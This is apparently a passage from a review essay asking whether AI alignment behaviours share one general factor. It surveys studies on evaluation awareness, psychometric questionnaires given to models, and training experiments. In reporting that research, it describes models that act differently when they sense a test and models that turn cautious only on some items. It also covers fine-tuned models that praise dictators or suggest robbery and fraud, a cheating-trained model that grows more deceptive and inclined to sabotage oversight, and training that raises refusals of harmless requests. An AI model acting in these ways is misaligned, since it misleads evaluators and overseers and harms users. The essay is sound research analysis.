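Models sometimes answer that they are being tested even after being told otherwise. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, gave models passages in the style of either AI researchers or ordinary users and asked whether they were in an evaluation. When the system prompt said they were deployed, models answered that it was an evaluation 15 to 55 percent of the time. Passages in the researchers' style raised the rate by 13 to 27 points. The rate was also 9 to 31 points higher for versions of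 models that reason before answering than for versions that don't.

These rates may overestimate awareness of testing in ordinary use, because the question itself suggests a possible test. But models differ enough in these rates that awareness could be a shared cause of scores on different tests.

The direction of evaluation awareness's effect on scores is less certain. Baek and colleagues argue that a model may also misbehave in a test because it detects signs that researchers hope to see something interesting. They found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of an evaluation. If awareness improves some scores and worsens others, it will produce negative correlations and could hide a general factor. If it improves most scores in some models and worsens most in others, a common factor will still appear, but it will measure how models react to being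 tested.

Petrova and Burden's list includes a behaviour called evaluation awareness, with an average score of 4.83. A high score means that a model behaves appropriately when it knows it is being tested, so the score doesn't measure how often the model notices a test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues developed a way to detect some altered behaviour from the answers alone. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench request or on only some of them. Then they looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. The method caught at least 80 percent of the selectively cautious models but also wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary ones. Detecting uniform caution required an earlier score from the same model, which is a limitation because a uniform improvement is the kind most likely to create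 a general factor.

A more direct test would present the same situations in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as close as possible to real use. If the common factor were much weaker in the realistic version, awareness of being tested would be a likely cause. Researchers could also measure how often each model recognises the scenarios as tests and subtract the part of its scores that this predicts, as they do with capability.

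### Measuring several traits by several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which separates traits from the methods used to measure them. The researcher measures each of several traits with each of several methods and compares the correlations.

For language models, the traits might be honesty, resistance to flattery, and not cheating on tasks. The methods might be conversations graded by a judge model, answers that a program can check, and records of what an agent does in a simulated workplace. Measuring each trait by each method gives nine tests, with 36 correlations between them. Nine of these are between tests that share a trait, nine are between tests that share a method, and 18 are between tests that share neither.

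These invented averages show what the correlations would look like in three cases:

| Pairs of tests | One general trait | Separate traits | Shared-method variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Evidence for a general alignment trait requires high correlations in the bottom row, where neither a shared topic nor a shared method can produce them. These correlations should also remain after controlling for capability, and should not depend on the models recognising that they are being tested.

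The two main alignment studies mostly fill different rows. The Prolific figure of 0.54 belongs in the middle row, and OpenAI's 0.107 belongs mostly in the bottom one. Together, these figures resemble the column for shared-method variance. But OpenAI's two sycophancy tests correlated strongly with each other, which fits separate traits better. The studies also used different models, so their numbers can't simply be combined into one table.

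*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* came close to the full design for bias, where several benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If those were distinct traits that the benchmarks measured well, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than race and gender scores from one benchmark. Instead, the mean correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores from different benchmarks. Racial and gender bias may be closely related in models, but that wouldn't explain why scores for the same bias disagree across benchmarks.

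Others have begun to apply the design to language models more generally. *Coordinates of Capability (2026)* proposes keeping the trait fixed while varying how the tester asks, for instance directly, in a paraphrase, or in another language. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for 25 models, but both of its methods are self-report questionnaires, so they have much in common. The study also collected ratings of actual responses and did not let judge models rate models from their own company, a precaution that is useful for alignment tests too.

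### A fair comparison with capability

To compare an alignment factor with the general capability factor, researchers would need to give the alignment and capability tests to the same models. The two sets of tests should be similar in number and reliability, be about equally far from their ceilings, and use scoring methods that match as closely as possible. Otherwise, longer tests or a wider range of models could make capability look more unified than it is.

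Scoring rules can affect what a test measures even when it has an answer key. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, and counted refusals as wrong answers. The model refused 666 of 1,000 questions, so its score mixes knowledge with willingness to answer, and presenting it in a table as a measure of only one would be misleading.

That study is still the closest to a fair comparison. The researchers gave capability and safety benchmarks to the same 53 models, with at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.29 higher when both were labeled capability than when both were labeled safety. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it was not due to older, weaker models.

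This supports a real difference, with some reservations. The researchers did not correct each correlation for reliability, and they used judge models only for the safety tests. Tests labelled as refusal or bias may also cover more varied behaviour than tests labelled as reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar measured capability and several propensities in the same nine models, testing three of them both with and without reasoning, and accounted for noise. For each evaluation, they estimated how much of the reliable variation between situations was specific to individual models rather than shared across models. The share was about 4 percent for capability, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models. It was about 97 percent for agents that had to follow a policy. For reward hacking it was about 10 percent, close to the figure for capability, so not every propensity varies more by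 model than capability does to the extent that policy following does.

Their analysis concerns differences between situations, not correlations between traits, but it does suggest a practical problem. If each model breaks a policy in different situations, its average score may depend heavily on which situations the tester chose. Such a test would need more scenarios than a mathematics benchmark to be equally reliable.

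The most informative next study would run the Prolific scenarios, OpenAI's evaluations and capability tests on the same broad set of models. If OpenAI's evaluations then correlated much more strongly, the narrow range of the original 13 models would be a likely reason for the low figure. If they still correlated weakly while the Prolific scenarios correlated strongly, the common judge, the common source of scenarios, or the choice of behaviours would be a better explanation.

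## Personality, values and tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

The search for a general alignment factor draws on research on human intelligence, but propensities are more like personality than intelligence. People's scores on ability tests produce one strong general factor, while psychologists usually describe personality with about five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the "Big Five").

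In *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, Tay and Ng (2018) contrast ability tests, which measure people's best performance, with questionnaires that ask people what they typically do.

The five traits partly overlap. One common personality inventory has 300 statements, 60 for each trait. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) reports an analysis in which each trait influenced nearly all of its own statements and about 60 of the other 240, and the traits correlated with one another. If the desirable ends of each pair of traits correlated at 0.2, the first component would capture 36 percent of the variance, compared with 20 percent if the traits were unrelated.

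Some psychologists regard such a component as a real general factor of personality. Others think it partly reflects a wish to look good, because people who exaggerate their virtues will score higher on all five traits. Using ratings from acquaintances removes that bias but can introduce another, since a friend may rate someone generously on everything. Similar problems arise with language models, because they can describe themselves flatteringly and are often graded by other language models.

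### Human questionnaires given to models

Researchers have given many human questionnaires to language models and interpreted the average scores as traits. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, checked whether the answers have the structure that would justify this. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One covers six traits, including honesty-humility, and the other covers dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They sampled each model about 400 times, varying the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

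An exploratory analysis of human answers to the six-trait questionnaire found seven factors that largely matched the theory behind it, but the models' answers produced mostly arbitrary groupings. A confirmatory analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo answered some questions identically every time, so correlations involving those questions could not be calculated.

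For both models that the researchers could analyse, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreement counts against the trait. This may be because some runs agree more readily than others with statements on any topic. Scores on the reverse-scored statements would then rise and fall together even if the statements had nothing else in common.

The averages alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores correlated at +0.40 with honesty-humility, whereas the human correlation was −0.33, so the scores can hardly mean the same thing in both.

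These results concern variation between runs of one model. They don't show whether different models differ along a few clear dimensions. In people, too, the ways one person varies from day to day can have a different structure from the ways people differ from each other.

### A questionnaire written for models

A questionnaire written for humans might also fail because it covers the wrong traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras therefore wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 questions in agree-or-disagree form gave five factors.

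Contreras then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Each model replied five times to 20 ordinary prompts, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three judge models rated replies from the whole set. The table gives correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge ratings | Human and judge ratings |
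|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

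People and judge models broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with a mean correlation of 0.51. The models' own descriptions had a mean correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this gap. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across factors, which would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The result for guardedness is especially informative because people rated that factor most reliably. Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the interval includes zero with 25 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

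The questionnaire had looked excellent by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor. The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave nearly identical loadings, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that each model answers consistently. When Contreras repeated the analysis without each developer in turn, the factors stayed mostly the same, though verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. The overall fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.65.

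A question's wording mattered more than its topic. Contreras also wrote 60 questions that describe a situation and offer four possible actions. The models' rankings on these questions were unrelated to their rankings on agree-or-disagree questions about the same topics (mean correlation −0.07). Some of the gap between self-report and behaviour may therefore come from the questionnaire format.

Responsiveness is the closest thing to a general factor in this study. Its questions come from 11 of the 12 topics Contreras started with, and together they describe a good assistant. He suggests that training may teach models a coherent way of presenting themselves without making their behaviour match it. Self-reported guardedness, the factor closest to refusal strictness, was almost independent of the other four factors.

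Responsiveness also raises a concern about judge models. The models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the judges' ratings than with people's ratings, and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the difference. Judge models and the models they grade may share a standard of good behaviour that differs somewhat from people's. The evidence is weak because it rests on one comparison, with a *p*-value of 0.04, among several that Contreras could have made. If the result holds up, agreement between judge models would be weaker support for an alignment factor than it appears.

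Petrova and Burden's scenarios mostly measure what a model does, so Contreras's results do not undermine their table as a whole. Their kill-switch scenario measures the model's stated opinion instead, which may be one reason self-preservation was unrelated to the other behaviours.

### Attitudes and answering styles

Questions about prejudice and morality have the same problem. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human scales of sexism, racism and moral values. Rewording the statements changed the models' answers about as much as it changes people's. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism scale when the order was reversed.

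The scales correlated in the directions that theory predicts. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (a patronising belief that women need protection) at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. But with 17 models, two unrelated scales would correlate beyond ±0.48 about one time in twenty, so none of these correlations is convincing alone.

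Jung and colleagues then gave the models related tasks. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted the stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were otherwise identical. The scale scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. Within some families, larger models scored lower on the racism scale but showed more racial bias in their housing advice.

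A word count is a crude measure of sexism, and each attitude had only one matching task. Even so, scales can correlate with each other as theory predicts and still predict little about a model's behavior. A general tendency to give the approved answer could cause this, because it would lower a model's sexism and racism scores together without changing the letters it writes.

Salecha and colleagues, whose work Contreras reviews, found that models shift their personality answers towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they see more of a questionnaire. More capable models shifted further. Like evaluation awareness, this could create a false general factor if some models shift more than others.

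Jung and colleagues did not run a factor analysis because they doubt that anyone knows what a proper sample of models would be. They cite two studies, one by Peereboom and colleagues and one by Sühr and colleagues, that found arbitrary factors in language models instead of the familiar ones found in people. They also cite similarly poor results for a test of values.

Clinical psychologists check for distorted answering before they interpret a personality profile. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the same idea to 20 models' reports of their own confidence. After answering a question, a model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was right. Cacioli classified four models' reports as uninterpretable. One Qwen reasoning model kept 97 percent of its wrong answers, so whether it kept an answer was almost useless for judging whether the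 answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw correct answers and keep incorrect ones. Among the other 16 models, the mean correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct was only 0.18.

Cacioli computed six indices of distorted answering and found that two components explained 94.6 percent of their variance. That figure depends heavily on how the indices are defined. One index is the sum of two others minus 1, and two more correlate at 0.99 and measure nearly the same thing. The screening procedure doesn't depend on this result and would be a sensible step before adding any self-reported trait to a score table.

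### Values in models' own writing

Researchers can avoid fixed answer options by inferring a model's values from what it writes. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find statements in other models' writing that express values, name those values and remove near-duplicates. It then scored 33 models on each value. Each model answered under 21 prompts designed to anchor it to particular values, which gave 693 rows of scores.

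A principal component analysis led them to five factors:

| Factor | Examples of values with high loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 |

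The alphas partly reflect selection, because Ye and colleagues dropped some values to get clearer loadings and more reliable factors. On held-out data, the five factors had a CFI of 0.68, far below the usual standard. Four broad values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values fit worse by CFI (0.56) but slightly better by RMSEA (0.10 against 0.12).

Ye and colleagues also used the factors to predict which of two models would be safer on a separate benchmark. These predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for predictions from the four Schwartz values, although the margins of error overlap. Models that scored higher on social responsibility, rule-following and rationality tended to be safer, while those that scored higher on risk-taking and self-competence tended to be less safe.

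Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. Reversing the risk-taking scores would make all correlations among the four factors positive, as a general alignment factor would require. But much of the variation came from the 21 prompts, which were designed to produce it. The correlations may describe which values a model expresses together when it plays a character, and released models could vary differently. One program also scored all the values from the same text, which can strengthen the correlations between them.

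Reversing the risk-taking scores also assumes that less risk is always better, but an assistant that avoided every risk would never recommend surgery or change working code, even when it should.

### Success inside a band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues modeled how test performance depends on propensities that can be too strong or too weak. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1 percent chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a system with moderate risk aversion makes the best choice. Refusing harmless requests is also a failure caused by too much caution.

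In the ordinary two-parameter IRT model, the chance of success keeps rising with the trait. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead give each question a lower limit *bₗ* and an upper limit *bᵤ*. If *r* is half the distance between them, the chance of success is

*P = σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a′(bᵤ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²*

where

*a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1*

The first curve in the numerator rises around the lower limit and the second falls around the upper limit, so their product is hill-shaped. The denominator sets the peak at 1, and *a′* makes the sides steeper for narrow bands so that the chance of success stays near one half at both limits.

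Take a band from −3 to 1 with *a* = 1. Half its width is 2, so *a′* is *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. For a model with θ = 1, at the upper limit, the two curves equal 0.999 and 0.5, and the denominator is 0.93, which gives a chance of 0.54. The chances at five levels are:

| Risk aversion (θ) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Across five models at these levels, the correlation between risk aversion and the chance of success is zero, even though risk aversion completely determines that chance. A reckless model and an over-cautious one can also get the same score.

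The width of the band depends on the question. Suppose a model has a bias towards red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias will. When the upper limit is infinite, having more of the trait never makes a wrong answer more likely, and the formula becomes the ordinary capability model.

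Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate a model's propensity by finding the value θ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. They tested 12 models on about 250 questions for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). GPT-4.1 assigned each question its band. The researchers instructed each model to show each propensity at seven levels, from −3 to +3. The estimates usually matched the instructed levels closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more in most cases, but the correlation for Nemotron on extraversion was only 0.12. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, which is extreme risk-seeking.

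The published default levels allow a rough check of whether these four propensities are correlated. Across the 12 models, five of the six correlations are between −0.26 and 0.40. The sixth, between extraversion and a preference for red, is 0.76. These two traits have no obvious connection, so the correlation may come from a shared quirk in how models answer multiple-choice questions.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each model, a program made predictions first from ratings of the abilities each question requires, then from those ratings plus the question's propensity bands. They measured accuracy as how often the program assigned a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it answered wrongly. On questions that the accompanying text did not always answer,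 adding the ultracrepidarianism band raised this measure from 0.673 to 0.689, averaged across models at a neutral setting.

On six existing benchmarks, adding the bands improved predictions by 0.019 when the program had not been trained on any questions from the benchmark being tested, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. When it had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which chance could explain. Propensities seem to add a little information that carries over to new tests. These predictions used the annotated bands without the hill-shaped formula, so they don't test whether the formula has the right shape.

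### The 28-propensity battery

In October 2026 Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including the Big Five, the ten Schwartz values, three dark traits, cooperativeness and need for power. They wrote a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity and used GPT-4o to generate 8,376 questions.

On the cooperativeness scale, a system at −3 would let its own power grid fail rather than connect it to a neighbour's. Too much cooperation is also a fault. In one question, two systems should process 50 files each, but an over-accommodating system risks a crash by taking on 90 to help its partner.

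GPT-5.1 then estimated the acceptable band for each question without being given the intended band. Both of its limits matched the intended limits exactly for 30.5 percent of questions and were within one level of them for 83.2 percent. This checks only internal consistency, because language models both wrote the questions and rated them using the same scales. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system, so it provides no evidence about how the 28 propensities correlate.

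Each question tests for either too little or too much of a tendency. The intended bands all run to one end of the scale, such as −1 to +3 or −3 to +1, so a single question works much like an ordinary capability question. Researchers can find the ideal level only by combining both kinds of question. A plain percentage of questions passed would be a poor summary, because an extreme loner and an extreme collaborator would both pass about half.

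### How one trait can look like two

Combining such questions also causes problems for the methods most alignment studies use. Principal component analysis and ordinary factor analysis assume straight-line relations, in which more of a trait steadily raises or lowers each score. Vanschuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, explain that data with ideal levels often produce an extra, artificial factor. Psychologists call these ideal-point or unfolding data.

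For example, tall people agree that they are tall and deny that they are short, short people do the opposite, and people of average height may deny both. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* describes how these consistent answers from people in the middle make a single attribute, height, look like more than one.

The battery's six kinds of cooperativeness question show how this works. Suppose seven models sit at the seven levels of the scale and pass a question whenever their level is inside its band. Three kinds of question detect too little cooperation, and three detect too much:

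| Model's cooperativeness | "Too little" questions passed | "Too much" questions passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Cooperativeness alone determines every answer, but scores on the two groups of questions correlate at −0.58 instead of −1. Models with cooperativeness near the middle of the range pass both groups, which weakens the negative correlation.

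In a principal component analysis of the six questions, the first component explains 58 percent of the variance. It contrasts the two groups and so reflects cooperativeness. The second component has an eigenvalue of 1.17 and explains 19 percent. It measures only closeness to the middle of the scale, but it could be mistaken for general good behaviour because all six questions load on it with the same sign. Parallel analysis would keep both components if there were thousands of models spread out in the same way.

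The distortion gets worse when most test-takers are near the middle, as people often are. Tay and Ng describe a long dispute about whether happiness and sadness are opposites or separate emotions. Factor analyses suggested they were separate, but people in a neutral mood often report being both slightly happy and slightly unhappy, which weakens the negative correlation that opposites should have.

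A researcher can look for this artefact by plotting the models' scores on one factor against their scores on the other. Two real, unrelated traits should give a shapeless cloud, whereas a single trait with an ideal level tends to give an arch. In the cooperativeness example, the model at level 0 is at the top of the arch and the models at the two extremes are at its ends.

Ideal-point scoring can reveal effects that ordinary scoring misses. Tay and Ng describe a comparison in which ideal-point scoring showed, for every measure of job performance, that conscientiousness helps only up to a point. Ordinary scoring showed this for 37.5 percent of the measures in one case and 75 percent in another. But some studies found no practical difference between the methods, and ideal-point scoring can also produce false curves when more of the trait is simply better.

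The main alignment studies all used linear or steadily increasing statistical models, which is reasonable when every failure on a test lies in the same direction. If all the sycophancy scenarios tempt a language model to give in, one that never gives in will get full marks. This becomes a problem when a table also includes tests of the opposite fault. Petrova and Burden's table has one such pair, resisting flattery and accepting valid corrections. A stubborn model should do well on the first but badly on the second. Both behaviours loaded positively on their general factor, so that factor is unlikely to measure stubbornness, though a harder corrections test might show more of a trade-off.

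## Whether training changes aligned behaviour as a whole

Correlations across models cannot show whether good behaviours share a cause, so researchers also train a model to change one behaviour and then measure others they did not target. If honesty and refusal depend on the same thing inside the model, training one should also change the other.

Almost any further training disturbs a model's behaviour, so researchers need a control copy that receives the same amount of training on similar material without the change they are studying. They also have to check that the model can still answer sensibly, since a confused model fails many tests at once. The tests of other behaviour must differ greatly from the training material, because a model trained to give bad advice about one medicine will probably give bad advice about another, and that would not be evidence of a general trait.

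### Training a narrow fault

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. In their most informative control, they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model was therefore responding to the code's apparent purpose as well as its content.

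The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the misalignment had spread.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained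 on bad car maintenance advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned in the same way, so the effect is more than a loss of safety training. Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the model is very unlikely to have copied its wider misbehaviour from the training data.

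The effect is less reliable in other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure or insecure code. Insecure code made only two of the open models significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became significantly more misaligned in one run. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In the runs where it appeared, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it did, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping early.

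The result also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on their benchmark. But many of the benchmark's questions concern safety and harm, so much of this change was close to the subject of the training.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes lists of thousands of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. To find these directions, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once.

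The researchers measured which features became more active after training on wrong answers and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, and selected ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Changes in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison of models trained on different subjects.

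This suggests how training on a narrow task could change a model's behaviour more broadly. A model first learns to predict text by many people, and it predicts that text better if it links traits that tend to occur together. For example, someone who knowingly writes harmful code may well be dishonest too. Fine-tuning on bad answers could strengthen the model's representation of the kind of character who would give them, and the model would then show that character's other habits as well.

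But the evidence suggests that there are several such characters. Steering the model with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to more factual errors. The kind of misalignment also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but OpenAI reports that it did not do so in models trained on bad legal information.

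Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive, hallucinated more and was more inclined to sabotage oversight. A developer relying only on the main test would have concluded that the training had not caused misaligned behaviour beyond cheating.

In a related experiment, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical replies after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. He extracted four directions for each of four subjects, and the sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the shared directions throughout training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the model without this training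 produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

A serious weakness of the removal result is that the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Without the narrow fault, there was nothing to spread, so the result cannot show that the shared directions carry only the spread. The addition result does not have this problem, but it comes from a single model. In that model, the control that defined emergent misalignment also failed. Training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and training on the same code presented as teaching material produced 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

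### Training towards good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote conversations in 12 subject areas that call for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and avoiding unnecessary risk. They then used reinforcement learning to train two models with the same amount of computation. One received only the standard data. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that data with these conversations and rewarded the beneficial traits.

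They repeated the experiment with conversations about health alone, and again with the original conversations but a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions:

| What replaced 5 percent of the data | Evaluations | Better than baseline | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits, 12 subjects | 53 on alignment and benefit to users | 44 | 30 |
| Beneficial behaviour, health only | 19 outside health | 17 | 14 |
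| Same 12-subject conversations, general helpfulness | 10 representative ones | Not reported | 0 |

The mean improvement was 9.1 percentage points in the main experiment and 11.3 points in the health-only one. Scores fell significantly on three of the 53 evaluations in the main experiment and on one of the 19 in the health-only experiment. The health-only model's largest reported gain was on impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat. Its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent, although none of the added data concerned code.

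The main model did significantly better than the helpfulness control on 7 of the same 10 evaluations, so the gains required rewarding the model for behaving well in difficult conversations, not just exposing it to them.

Greater caution explains some of the improvement. After training, the refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by a mean of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison leaves out the prompts that either model refused, which may be the hardest ones, but it is good evidence that refusals don't explain all of the improvement.

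Higher capability may explain another part of the improvement. The trained model scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software repair. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training did no damage. But the results also show that capability changed along with alignment, and better knowledge or reasoning could raise scores on factual accuracy and health advice. Higher capability is a less likely reason for the drop in cheating.

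The gains were smaller on evaluations built from real use, which are a useful check on evaluation awareness. The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from OpenAI's products, with a mean gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The mean gain across all 53 evaluations was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have improved by about 11.5 points on average. Good behaviour did spread to realistic conversations, but the overall mean probably overstates the improvement users would notice.

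These experiments show that good behaviour can spread from one subject to another, but they are weaker evidence that it spreads from one trait to another. The health-only experiment restricted the topic but still rewarded beneficial behaviour in general. A model that learns to be honest with patients might well be honest about code, but that is the same trait in a new subject. A better test would reward a single trait, such as admitting uncertainty, and measure whether the model also flattered and cheated less.

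Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice, to see whether the earlier training would limit the damage. These are the falls in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
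| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the fault spread much less to other behaviour in the second model. Training can therefore change how strongly behaviours are linked. The comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

### Faults that change separately

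If alignment were a single dimension, training that damaged one aligned behaviour should damage the others too. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by measuring truthfulness and general misalignment after training on insecure code. Misalignment increased significantly in 7 runs (28 percent, which implies about 25 in total), truthfulness fell significantly in 13, and both happened in 5. Two unrelated effects would coincide in three or four runs, so the overlap is barely more than chance would produce.

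This count may understate the connection, because it treats a change that just misses statistical significance as no change. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code worsened all six measures. Errors or misbehaviour rose by 23.1 points for deception, 19.5 for TruthfulQA and 13.4 for the general alignment benchmark. The effect was strongest for the behaviours closest to writing bad code without saying so.

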